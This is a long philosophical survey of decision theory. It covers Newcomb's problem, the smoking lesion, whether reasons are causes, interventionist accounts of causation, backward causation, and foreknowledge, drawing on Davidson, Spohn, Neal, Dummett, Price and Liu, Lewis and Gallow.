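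Causal theorists can answer the challenge with a case in which that question does seem to help. Take the agent in the first table, and suppose she can learn nothing about the lesion by introspection. A doctor offers her a free scan that would show whether she has it. She knows she would smoke whatever the result, since smoking is worth $1,000 more in either row. If having the scan is no evidence about the lesion, she values accepting it at $501,000. If she refuses, she will abstain, which she values at $794,000. So she would pay up to $293,000 to avoid a free scan, although neither refusing it nor abstaining would make her healthier. A causal reasoner would smoke with or without the scan and would pay nothing to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen (2024) with showing that only CDT respects the value of information.

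An evidentialist can reply that the scan would change what her choice is evidence of. Abstaining is good news only while she doesn't know whether she has the lesion, so she would give up that good news by looking. This explains her preference, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks good news about a settled fact is worth a sacrifice.

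## What counts as a causal explanation of a decision?

Eells's defense of EDT assumes that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so it also assumes that beliefs and desires cause choices. Many philosophers of the 1950s denied that they do. They thought that we give someone's reasons to show the point of what she did, and that looking for causes is a separate task, better left to physiologists.

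Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* convinced many philosophers that the reasons people act on are causes of their actions. His main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Suppose Ruth cycles to work, knowing that it will both save her money on fuel and give her exercise. She wants both, but she may cycle only to save money. Both reasons show the point of cycling equally well, so something else must make it true that she acted on only one of them. Davidson's answer was that only that one caused her to cycle. He challenged anyone who disagreed to find another meaning for the "because" in "she cycled because she wanted to save money".

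### Are reasons causes?

Davidson's opponents thought that reasons are too closely tied to acts to be their causes. Since Hume, many philosophers have held that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. But suppose a visitor says he intends to ring a doorbell, knows he has to press the button, and is able to press it, yet doesn't. Unless he has forgotten or changed his mind, we will doubt that he had the intention. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright concluded from such links that we cannot establish an intention and the act it leads to separately, as we could with a cause and its effect.

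Davidson had already replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, whereas causation holds between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but a dropped cigarette may still have started the fire. Likewise, an intention can be a cause even though we often judge it by what follows. We may also have separate evidence of the visitor's intention, such as a remark he made on the way.

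Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man pumping poisoned water into a house's cistern. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he may say that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he may say that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of the same movements, and neither mentions an earlier event that set them off. Anscombe also pointed out that a mental cause need not be a reason. Someone who jumps because a face appeared at the window can tell us what made him jump, but he did not jump for a reason.

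Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows about the poison but doesn't care, because he only wants his usual pay. His arm moves just as the murderer's does, and he knows the same facts about the water. Yet the murderer pumps to poison the household, and he pumps to earn his wages. Anscombe's followers say the difference lies in how each man understands what he is doing, which he knows without observing himself. A causal theorist can accept this and add that each man's understanding guides what he does next. The murderer, for example, would keep pumping if his wages stopped.

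Davidson himself raised a harder problem ten years later, in *Freedom to Act*. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how a desire and belief must cause a movement for it to be intentional.

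Later causal theorists proposed that an intentional movement must respond to the details of the agent's plan. If the climber had planned to let the rope out slowly, a deliberate movement would have been slow, but his nerves would still have loosened his grip suddenly.

Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), argues instead that explanations by reasons are not causal. They identify the goal at which the agent directed an act. We find this goal by asking which one makes the best sense of what the agent does and would do in other circumstances. If the climber could have got rid of the other man only by cutting the rope, his nerves would still have loosened his hands and he would not have reached for a knife. Getting rid of the man was therefore not his goal. If Ruth would take a free bus instead of cycling, she cycles to save money.

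Alfred Mele objected to theories like Sehon's with a story about Martians who disable parts of a man's brain and move his body themselves, always exactly as he intends. The man's movements make sense given his goals, and would still do so in other circumstances, but he does not seem to be acting. The case is also awkward for causal theorists who rely on movements being responsive to a plan, since the Martians respond to every detail of the man's plan.

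Deviant chains are only a limited objection to Davidson. They show that a reason can cause a movement without the agent acting for that reason, but his argument about Ruth requires only the converse, that nobody acts for a reason unless it causes the act. Sehon asks what Ruth would do if the bus were free, but a causal theorist would use that test too.

### What would have changed the decision?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that we causally explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. On this account, a factor explains a decision if changing the factor would have changed the decision. The change has to be an intervention, of the kind that the do-operator represents, so that it can affect the decision only through that factor.

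If Ruth would drive instead of cycling once her employer paid for her fuel, her wish to save money explains why she cycles. If she would keep cycling even if she got all the exercise she wanted at a gym, her wish for exercise does not explain her cycling.

The simple test fails when a second reason would take over if the first were absent. Suppose Ruth thinks only about money, but if fuel were free she would think about exercise and cycle for that reason. Taking away her wish to save money would then change nothing, although it is the reason she acts on. This is the problem of the backup assassin again, and the usual remedy is to add the intermediate steps to the model. If we hold fixed that Ruth does not think about exercise, she drives when we take away her wish to save money, but still cycles when we take away her wish for exercise. The refined test correctly identifies saving money as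 her reason, though we may need to know a good deal about her thinking to apply it.

Woodward's theory also avoids a difficulty in Davidson's. Davidson thought that a strict law covers every pair of cause and effect, and that all strict laws are physical. Critics replied that Ruth's desire would then have its effects because of its physical properties, and that its being a desire to save money would make no difference. Woodward doesn't require a strict law, since it is enough that Ruth's decision would change if her desire did.

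This notion of a cause is similar to von Wright's, though it may seem too thin to someone who thinks of causes as pushes and pulls. Von Wright understood a cause as something we could use to bring about its effect, and he denied that reasons are causes in this sense. But an employer who pays for Ruth's fuel to get her to drive seems to be using her reasons to bring about an act.

### One choice at three levels

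Maya has driven to a party. Someone offers her a glass of wine, and she says no. We could explain her refusal by her belief that she has to drive home, by her policy of never drinking when she has the car, or by the activity in her brain just before she spoke.

If a sober friend had offered to drive, Maya would no longer have believed that she had to drive, and she would have taken the wine. Her belief therefore passes the test. Her policy also passes, because she would have taken the wine if it had allowed her one glass.

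Her brain activity passes if we describe it at the right level of detail. A surgeon who stimulated her brain so that she formed the opposite intention would have changed her answer. But most slight changes to the exact pattern of firing would not have changed it. Stephen Yablo illustrates the point with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's redness explains more than its exact shade, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

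Jaegwon Kim argued that explanations at different levels do compete. If Maya's brain activity was enough to produce the refusal, her belief seems to have played no part in causing it, unless the belief was that activity. An interventionist can reply that an outcome may not depend on a factor that was enough to produce it. The exact pattern of firing was enough for the refusal, but Maya would also have refused with a slightly different pattern. She would not have refused if she had believed someone else was driving.

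Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can change Maya's belief without changing her brain, so an intervention on the belief would also change something else that affects her answer, which the definition of an intervention forbids. Woodward answered that the definition should exempt factors that could not have stayed the same when the belief changed. A family cannot cut its total spending without cutting its spending on something in particular, but we can still ask whether the lower total kept the family out of debt. Woodward had to amend the theory to allow this, but without such an amendment we could hardly test the effect of any total or average.

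The three explanations also answer different questions. Maya's belief explains why she refused this glass when she would have accepted one on another evening. Her policy explains why she refuses whenever she has the car. Her brain activity explains how she came to speak the words when she did. Explanations of the same fact at the same level can compete, as when one guest thinks Maya refused because she was driving and another thinks she refused because she dislikes wine. An explanation at one level can also fail while one at another level succeeds. If she refuses wine so automatically that she would have said no even if she had come by taxi, her habit explains the refusal and her belief about driving does not.

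All three explanations can therefore be true at once. But the levels can conflict when Maya is deciding. She may think that this one glass would do no harm, but also that a rule with exceptions would soon stop protecting her. She could know the full causal explanation of her decision and still not know whether to evaluate the glass or the policy.

### Explaining a Newcomb chooser

A participant in Newcomb's problem faces the same difficulty, although her choice is easy to explain. Her disposition to reason in a certain way causes her choice, and signs of that disposition led the predictor to make the forecast. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) appeals to Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause.

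The interventionist test supports this account. If someone had changed her disposition before the predictor examined her, both the prediction and the choice would have been different. If a stranger had later talked her into the other choice, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, only the choice would have been different. If the predictor had misread the examination results, the prediction would have been different but her choice would not, because she doesn't know what was predicted. We can explain the correlation without supposing that her choice influenced the earlier prediction.

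*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes the standard problem, in which the predictor only predicts, from a variant in which the predictor makes sure of being right by interfering with the agent's decision. It treats genetically influenced choices as equivalent to the variant. The distinction matters if the gene bypasses the agent's reasoning, because her reasons would then explain her choice no better than the climber's desire explains his letting go. But a common cause can influence a decision without interfering with it. A gene might change what the agent wants, and her wants would then explain her choice in the ordinary way.

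A complete causal explanation of the participant's choice may still leave her with something to decide. Neal reports J. L. Mackie's view that if her earlier character determines her choice, it is pointless to ask what she should do. Mackie softened this view for cases where her character only influences the choice. The view seems too strong even when her character determines the choice, because it may do so through her deliberation. If she would have chosen differently after reaching a different conclusion, her deliberation passes the test and belongs in the explanation.

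One-boxers and two-boxers can accept this whole explanation and still disagree about whether the participant should treat her act as open, or the disposition that produces it. An agent who uses a causal graph treats one variable as open, takes its causes as given, and asks what would follow from each of its possible values.

### Where could the agent intervene?

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran uses questions like this to classify both problems and theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sorts Newcomb-like problems by their opportunities for causal intervention. The open textbook chapter *Intervention* adapts one of his diagrams, in which an agent's physiology influences her character, which in turn influences her behavior, with plans somewhere between character and behavior. A Newcomb-like problem arises when a stage before behavior also influences the state of the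 world that she cares about.

In the smoking lesion problem, the causal branch starts at the agent's physiology. She could never have removed the lesion by choosing differently, so even an agent who evaluates her character as well as her acts has no reason to give up smoking. In Newcomb's problem, it starts at her character, which she might have changed before the prediction.

The chapter includes a case from Derek Parfit in which the branch starts later still. A driver has broken down in the desert at midnight. He offers a passing stranger a reward for rescuing him, which he can pay only after they reach his home. He would prefer not to pay once he is safe, but he cannot lie convincingly, because he blushes or his voice gives him away. His plan therefore influences both what the stranger believes and what the driver himself does later. He can still choose the plan while the stranger is deciding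 whether to help, so he has a causal reason to form a sincere plan to pay, even though paying will gain him nothing once he is home.

According to *Intervention*, causal decision theorists place the choice at the behavior end of the diagram, and functional decision theorists place it as far back as possible. Evidential decision theorists don't intervene anywhere; they condition on the act. The description of FDT cannot be quite right, because the lesion lies further back than character and functional decision theorists don't treat it as open. They treat the output of a decision procedure as open, which is a different kind of variable from a stage in someone's life.

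*Decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast for artificial agents. One agent represents its action as the choice, with no causal arrow from the action to the box, and takes both boxes. Another represents the choice as its "innards", the circuitry between its senses and its actions. Since the innards can also cause outside events, this agent can count their effect on the predictor's forecast.

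Causal theorists can accept some of this without taking one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by developing a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Someone who failed to prepare and now faces the boxes should take both. On this view, we can assess an act given the circumstances without excusing the mistakes that led to them.

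The compromise separates the rationality of an act from the rationality of the character it comes from. *Intervention* contrasts this with what it calls the unity of rationality, the principle that an act is rational only if it is also rational to plan it and to have the traits that lead to the plan. Anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to take one box. But the principle is close to what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about, so a two-boxer can reject it for the same reason she rejects one-boxing. Maya may regret having a policy and still think it was sensible to adopt it.

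### Spohn's early decision

Spohn tries to reach one-boxing without the principle. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but he came to see the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality as self-pitying. He still thinks the causal theory is correct, but he thinks causal theorists have put the decision in the wrong place.

He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading device will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, you will keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon, drinking will only make you sick. If you foresee this tonight, it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

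Spohn distinguishes the act of drinking from the decision to drink, which he treats as the cause of the act. By a decision he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If you leave the decision until noon, you will rationally decide not to drink and will not get the money. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reading on the device and your act the next day. If you reason causally about this earlier decision, you will decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth more to you than avoiding a few hours of sickness.

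Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure. If the participant has already decided when the predictor examines her, her decision can cause both the prediction and her act. Deciding on one box then has a much higher expected utility than deciding on both. The expected utilities are the same as in the evidential calculation, but Spohn derives them from the decision's causal influence on the later prediction.

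Eells had used a similar graph to defend two-boxing. In Eells's version, some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, so the participant's knowledge of her own decision screens off her act from the prediction. In Spohn's version, the decision itself influences the prediction, and this influence remains relevant even when she knows her decision. The two versions differ on the factual question of whether changing the decision would have changed the prediction.

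Ordinary graphs of a choice include the act but leave out the decision. When Spohn removes the decision from a graph that includes both, he draws what he calls a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction to record that the two had a common cause. The arrow points backward in time but does not represent backward causation. An arrow from the prediction to the act would lose this information, because an agent who evaluates an act deletes the arrows leading into it.

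Spohn takes a correlation into account only when the agent's own decision is the common cause, so his theory is less evidential than the shadow arrow makes it look. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises smoking. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he advises against having the desire, and so against smoking.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with another way to arrive at one-boxing, which is to add non-causal knowledge to a causal model. This is meant to follow Nozick's story more closely than an early decision does.

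Neal objects that Spohn's account conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, the predictor examines the participant and fills the boxes before she enters a separate room, where she has ample time to think. She may first have heard of the problem that day. Spohn has to say that she had decided before the examination and only discovers her decision by thinking it over.

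Spohn admits that this sounds strange and calls it the one weak point of his account of Newcomb's problem. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held before you considered the question. But that belief follows at once from things you already know, whereas people who think about Newcomb's problem for years sometimes change sides, as Spohn did. A predictor who had examined him in 1976 would have found a committed two-boxer, and it is hard to believe that Spohn was already a one-boxer without knowing it.

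He could reply that a good predictor would have foreseen his change of mind. The predictor would then have relied on the traits that later led him to reconsider, and those traits would be the common cause. The decision would come after the prediction, as in Eells's graph, and the causal argument for taking two boxes would apply again.

Spohn's account also needs the early decision to hold. Someone who has decided on one box would still expect to gain $1,000 by taking both, which is why Jeffrey's rule rejected one-boxing. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. This is a plausible account of resolve, but it gives a causal reasoner who is thinking the matter over no reason to take one box, since by Spohn's standard she has not decided.

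Neal mentions a proposal that the predictor use electrical recordings of the brain, which reveal decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of them. The decision would then come before the prediction, as Spohn's account requires. But Neal dismisses the proposal as ridiculous, since it leaves the participant less than half a second to deliberate after the boxes are filled. She could influence the prediction in this version only because it differs from the original problem.

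### Choosing a decision theory

Sjölander moves the open variable further back than Spohn does. He adds two variables to the causal model, one for the decision theory the agent follows and one for the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent's theory influences the act and may also influence the prediction. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education will make the same prediction if the agent's theory changes but those facts don't. A predictor who also studies eye movements, body language or brain activity might detect the change.

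Sjölander then compares theories from the position of a policymaker who could decide, perhaps through education, which theory everyone follows. The best theory is the one that would give people the highest average payoff. If x is the smaller prize and z the larger, the average payoff under a theory is:

- x × P(take both boxes) + z × P(predictor expects one-boxing)

He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the averages their theory uses, and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential reasoners to take one box. Causal reasoners take both. If everyone followed CDT instead of EDT, the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise by some amount Δ. People would gain x and lose z × Δ, so CDT does better exactly when Δ < x/z. With the usual prizes of x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001.

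If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If the predictor would remain 99% accurate whichever theory the policymaker chose, it would predict two-boxing with probability 0.99 under CDT and 0.01 under EDT. Δ would be 0.98, and EDT would do better by $979,000.

The evidential calculation had the same threshold of 0.001, but there it applied to a correlation between the act and the contents of the box, whereas Sjölander's Δ is the causal effect of a decision theory on a prediction. The two can differ greatly. A predictor could be very accurate because people with a certain education tend to one-box, even though teaching them a different theory would not change any forecast. A policymaker therefore cannot work out which theory to promote from the predictor's record alone.

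Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His measure makes the claim precise, but it ranks theories for someone who can choose which one people follow. A participant in front of the boxes is not in that position. The theory she follows has already had any effect it will have on the prediction. A two-boxer can accept Sjölander's result and, because Δ is large, teach her children to take one box, while still taking both boxes herself.

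A one-boxer might answer that the participant is still choosing which theory to follow, because she could revise it as she deliberates. But that revision would come after the prediction. Δ is the relevant number only if her theory changed early enough for the predictor to detect it, which raises the same question about timing as Spohn's early decision.

### When the predictor runs a simulation

Neal keeps the act as the open variable and argues for one-boxing differently. The argument depends on how the predictor works, which most versions of the problem don't specify.

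A predictor who is right slightly more than half the time could rely on statistical patterns, such as a link between people's answers and their age or the courses they took. The participant's thinking after the examination does not help produce the forecast, and Neal argues that she should take both boxes.

Such patterns could not support near-perfect predictions of people who have ample time to think and are free to change their minds. Neal argues that the predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts accurately. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious too. Its experience would be just like that of the person in the room, and neither could tell whether she was the person or the simulation.

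Suppose the participant gives a probability of s to being the simulation, and cares about the real person's winnings whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real person, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. The causal comparison is therefore:

- Gain from taking one box: s × $1,000,000
- Gain from taking both boxes: (1 − s) × $1,000

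One-boxing is better if s is greater than 1/1,001. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it is better by $499,500. She counts only what her act would cause, so CDT itself favors one-boxing here.

Neal adds that if simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several to compensate, the participant may do best by choosing at random. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and that each simulation and the participant independently take both boxes with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The participant gains an average of 10 cents from sometimes taking the extra $1,000. The box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which happens about three times in 100 million and costs the participant an average of 3 cents. The participant therefore does slightly better than someone who always takes one box.

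We can predict many choices almost perfectly without simulation. If a philosopher has defended two-boxing for forty years, her publications may be enough. But she could make the same inference from her own record, like the philosophy student on the game show. Neal's version excludes such cases by requiring that nothing a participant knows about herself should affect how reliable she thinks the prediction is. The predictor must also be reliable about people who have never thought about the problem. Such prediction would plausibly require something like a simulation, although nobody has ruled out a shortcut.

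The argument also depends on functionalism. Suppose a participant is certain that no computer could be conscious. She can tell that she is conscious, so she concludes that she is not the simulation, and as a causal reasoner she takes both boxes. An accurate simulation of her would go through the same steps, whether or not it was conscious, and also choose both boxes, so she would find the opaque box empty.

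## Must influence run forward in time?

Neal's participant takes one box for a causal reason. She may be the simulation, in which case her choice comes before the predictor fills the box. A participant who knew she was the real person would have the same kind of reason if she could influence the past. CDT allows for this because its formula counts whatever an act influences, regardless of when it happens.

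Most philosophers have assumed that influence never runs backward in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, Hume defined a cause as the earlier of two events, and philosophers paid little attention to backward causation until Michael Dummett and Antony Flew debated it in the 1950s. If Hume's definition is right, no choice can influence an earlier prediction. But a one-boxer may question why whether she gets the million dollars should depend on how "cause" is defined.

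### A word that prevents bills

In 1954, Dummett accepted that causes cannot come after their effects. He thought a cause starts a process and its effects are later stages of that process. But he allowed that a later event might sometimes explain an earlier one "quasi-causally". In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) use an example of his to argue against causal decision theory.

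Dummett imagines that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. He thinks it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the next letter will not be a bill. Someone might object that the envelope either contains a bill already or doesn't, so the word is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett replies that the word prevents anyone from having sent him a bill the day before. He doesn't claim that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend.

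Ten years later, in *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) dropped the "quasi" and wrote of backward causation. He compared the objection about the envelope to an argument popular in London during the bombing. It went that either you will be killed in this raid or you won't. If you will, taking shelter won't help, and if you won't, you don't need to, so there is no point in taking shelter.

Dummett finds the mistake in the second half of the argument. Suppose you are going to survive. In a weak sense of "if", it follows that you will survive even if you stay in the street. But if you are going to take shelter, it may also be true, in the same weak sense, that you will be killed if you stay. So the first statement doesn't show that taking shelter is useless. Similarly, the fact that an envelope contains no bill doesn't show that saying "Click!" had nothing to do with it.

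The dominance argument for two-boxing has a similar form, with one case for a full box and one for an empty box. Two-boxers can reply that they also assume the choice does not influence the contents, whereas a shelter obviously influences who survives. This reply is fair, but it means they need a reason for the assumption beyond the fact that the box is already full or empty.

Price and Liu turn the example into a Newcomb problem by making Dummett pay 2 pence each time he says the word. Suppose that half of the envelopes he opens without saying it contain a bill, and that each bill costs him 240 pence. He loses 2 pence per envelope if he says "Click!" and an average of 120 pence if he keeps quiet, so an evidential reasoner would pay. If the word has no influence on the post, a causal reasoner would keep quiet, because this saves 2 pence whatever is in the envelope. But if the word does prevent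 bills, as Dummett came to say, a causal reasoner would also pay. So when Dummett started calling the connection causal instead of quasi-causal, he reversed what CDT recommends, even though nothing about the envelopes had changed.

### Price and Liu's dilemma

From this, Price and Liu develop a general argument against CDT:

1. To apply CDT, an agent has to know what her act would influence.
2. In cases like "Click!" and Newcomb's problem, people can disagree about this because they disagree about what counts as influence.
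3. A definition of influence either mentions what it is rational to do or doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, causal theorists have to explain why a rational agent should always choose in accordance with it. For example, if causes must come first by definition, why should Dummett refuse to use a reliable method of avoiding bills just because the word comes later?
5. If it does, we have to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before we can know whether it influences the bill, so CDT can't tell us whether to say it.

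Someone who defines influence in terms of rational choice can't also define rational choice in terms of influence without circularity. Price and Liu think she must instead use the evidential account of rationality, which favors paying the tuppence and taking one box.

Causal theorists can answer that influence has an obvious practical use, which Cartwright (1979) describes in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*. Her insurer, which served college teachers, told her in a letter that its customers lived longer than other people, but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Cartwright argues that only causal laws can explain the difference between ineffective strategies for living longer, like buying the policy, and effective ones, like giving up smoking. She thinks the difference is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. For example,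 when the French were building a canal in Central America, they discovered that spraying oil on swamps controlled malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not.

Price and Liu reply that causes can explain why a strategy is effective only if we can recognize effective strategies without first settling what causes what. We can do this in the oil and blanket cases, but people disagree about whether saying "Click!" is effective.

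Cartwright's own test for causes has the same difficulty. She proposes that one factor causes another if it makes the other more likely in every set of situations that are alike in all other causal respects. If we apply this to the absence of a bill and hold fixed whether the sender put one in the envelope, saying "Click!" makes no difference. But Cartwright tells us not to hold fixed anything that the candidate cause itself brings about, and Dummett thinks saying the word brought it about that the sender didn't send a bill. So we have to know whether he is right before we can apply the test. Cartwright accepts that her test does not define causation, since it uses the notion of a cause.

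Another causalist reply is that if Dummett had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill, and he would have been tuppence richer. Price and Liu answer that this counterfactual is also in dispute. In a passage they quote, Dummett has a one-boxer tell a two-boxer that if he had opened only one box, the psychologist would have put more money in it. Two-boxers will call this backtracking. This counterfactual does suppose a different past, but the one-boxer claims that this part of the past depends causally on the choice.

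Causal theorists do better if they choose a definition that doesn't mention time. On Woodward's account, the word influences the bill if intervening from outside on whether Dummett says the word would change whether there is a bill. Dummett could test this by tossing a coin to decide when to say "Click!". If he still never found a bill after saying it, an interventionist could conclude that the word prevents bills, and a causal reasoner should pay the tuppence. If the pattern disappeared, it probably had an ordinary source. Perhaps he had been saying the word when he unconsciously noticed something about an envelope that suggested good news.

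Woodward's definition also partly explains why choice should respect causation, since it picks out the correlations that still hold when we exploit them. But Price and Liu think they can challenge any definition by imagining a useful correlation that fails it. Against Woodward, they could imagine a predictor who foresees deliberate choices but not coin tosses. People who decide to take one box get a million, but people who take one box because of a coin toss do no better than chance. An interventionist would say that the choice doesn't influence the contents, and a one-boxer would again ask why that should matter to her.

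Price and Liu judge a policy by whether people who adopt it would get richer over a long series of cases, so they don't recommend acting on every correlation. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer. People who give up smoking to make cancer less likely have the gene as often as smokers do. They get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking, so even an evidential reasoner should smoke. Both sides agree that one-boxers do get richer. But causal theorists can deny that this settles the question, because they think each one-boxer could have had $1,000 more.

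### Looking first

A more direct way to test whether an act influences the past is to find out what happened and then try to act in a way that doesn't fit it. Philosophers call this bilking. Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, traces the term to Flew and discusses Max Black's example of a man, Houdini, whose predictions match later coin tosses. To test whether the tosses cause the predictions, we could wait until Houdini has predicted heads and then try to stop the coin from landing heads. If we can stop it whenever we like, the tosses don't cause the predictions.

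Dummett considers how such a test might fail. The young men of a tribe travel for two days, hunt lions for two days, and travel home for two days. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, because the hunts went badly whenever a chief stopped after day four, when the hunting ends. We challenge him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowardly. Sometimes he dances and the report was true, which gives us a counterexample. Other times a snakebite or an enemy attack prevents him from dancing, or he dances and later learns that the observers lied. If counterexamples are rare and he isn't prevented from dancing suspiciously often, he can keep believing both that his dancing is correlated with earlier bravery and that he is free to dance or not.

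But Dummett thinks the chief can then no longer suppose that he can find out what the young men did independently of whether he intends to dance. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that an agent can intentionally bring about a past event without any such limit on her knowledge. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, denies that Dummett's defense applied only to agents who don't know whether the past event occurred. *The impossibility of backwards causation* argues that the conditions Dummett described show that agents cannot cause past events.

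In Newcomb's problem, an agent who could see into the opaque box could try to bilk the predictor. If she saw a million dollars and took both boxes, the prediction would be wrong, and if many people did this, the predictor's accuracy would fall. The standard problem prevents this by hiding the contents. Two-boxers think hiding them makes no difference to what she should do, because a friend who could see inside would advise her to take both boxes whatever the opaque box contained.

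### Lewis and the crystal ball

Lewis took two boxes, but he thought evidence from the future could matter. Under his Principal Principle, a rational agent who knows the chance of an event should normally be that confident that it will happen. He made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. If the ball shows tails, the agent should expect tails even if the coin is fair.

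Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's two-boxing. Suppose someone offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you correctly bet on heads or $50 if you correctly bet on tails. A reliable informant with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time.

| | Expected value from the chances | Expected value from the informant |
|---|---|---|
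| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

If you have to bet, Lewis can tell you to follow the informant and bet on tails. Now suppose you may also decline to bet, and that the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails if you do. The informant's figure is then conditional on something you choose. Lewis insisted that CDT should weight states by their unconditional probabilities, which Price takes to be 50% each, so CDT tells you to bet on heads. It seems absurd that the right bet should change just because you can now turn down a free bet, which nobody would want to do. Lewis could avoid the change by recommending heads in both versions, but he would then be ignoring the crystal ball. He could also recommend tails in both, but that would apparently mean abandoning his own decision theory.

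Lewis can answer Price's objection if you can have a probability for your own act. Suppose you are 90% sure that you will bet. Your unconditional probability for heads is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. Betting on heads is worth $5.90 and betting on tails is worth $47.05, so CDT agrees with the informant. The same holds whenever you are more than about 34% sure that you will bet. Price's objection therefore depends on the claim that you can't have such probabilities, and he does accept the view that deliberation crowds out prediction.

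This calculation doesn't help with another version of the game, in which a fair coin determines whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000 (tails) or nothing (heads). The informant says that the coin lands tails 99% of the time for people who take one box and heads 99% of the time for people who take both. Lewis's theory still recommends taking both boxes, because the choice has no influence on the coin. He can accept the 99% figures as conditional probabilities and deny that you should base your choice on them. His exception for crystal balls is about what to believe, and it would commit him to one-boxing only if CDT used those conditional probabilities.

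Price thinks Lewis should have treated causation as Ned Hall treats chance. Hall avoids exceptions to the Principal Principle by saying that chances are unusual when crystal balls exist. Price suggests that we can likewise say causation is unusual in Newcomb's problem and the choice influences the opaque box's contents. Or we can keep the ordinary notion of causation and accept that CDT has exceptions. Price thinks one-boxing is rational on either description. Price and Liu compare two-boxers to someone who sees tails in a crystal ball and still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair.

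Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think a causal theorist could accept this comparison. She would follow the chances and ignore the crystal ball, a position Price calls "mad-dog objectivism". Others would find her choices absurd, but they would be judging her by standards she rejects. One-boxers and two-boxers judge each other in the same way.

Causal theorists don't need to go this far, because the two cases differ. When the coin lands tails, someone who bet on heads has to admit that she would have done better by betting on tails. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty doesn't have to admit that she would have done better by taking one box, since she thinks that would have left her with nothing.

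### Deciding with news from the future

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends a causal theory that takes foreknowledge into account without endorsing one-boxing. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that future events themselves cause, such as the testimony of a reliable oracle. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you it will land tails. If you calculate the bet's value from the coin's chances alone, it is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, but taking it would be a clear mistake because you know you would lose.

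Gallow's solution is to hold fixed everything causally independent of the choice, including how the coin actually lands. We already reason this way about the past. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you can say you would have won, even though the chance of heads was only 50%. With the outcome held fixed, the bet is worth −$50, so under CDT you should refuse it.

Information from the future can sometimes make a choice evidence about the past. In one example, Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts, and an oracle says that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and that doing so would cause Santa to have given it to you. Price and Liu describe the same step from rational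 action to backward causation. Hitchcock's method of supposing the act first and adding the oracle's evidence afterward also recommends putting the sticker on your own gift.

Gallow thinks you have no reason to prefer either gift. The sticker gives you control over what you should believe about the toy but no control over who gets it, and he thinks we easily confuse the two. To avoid the confusion, he recommends taking the point of view of someone who knows more. Suppose your sister wants to pay $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and you can see whether it contains the toy or the coal. Either way, you would think she was wasting her money.

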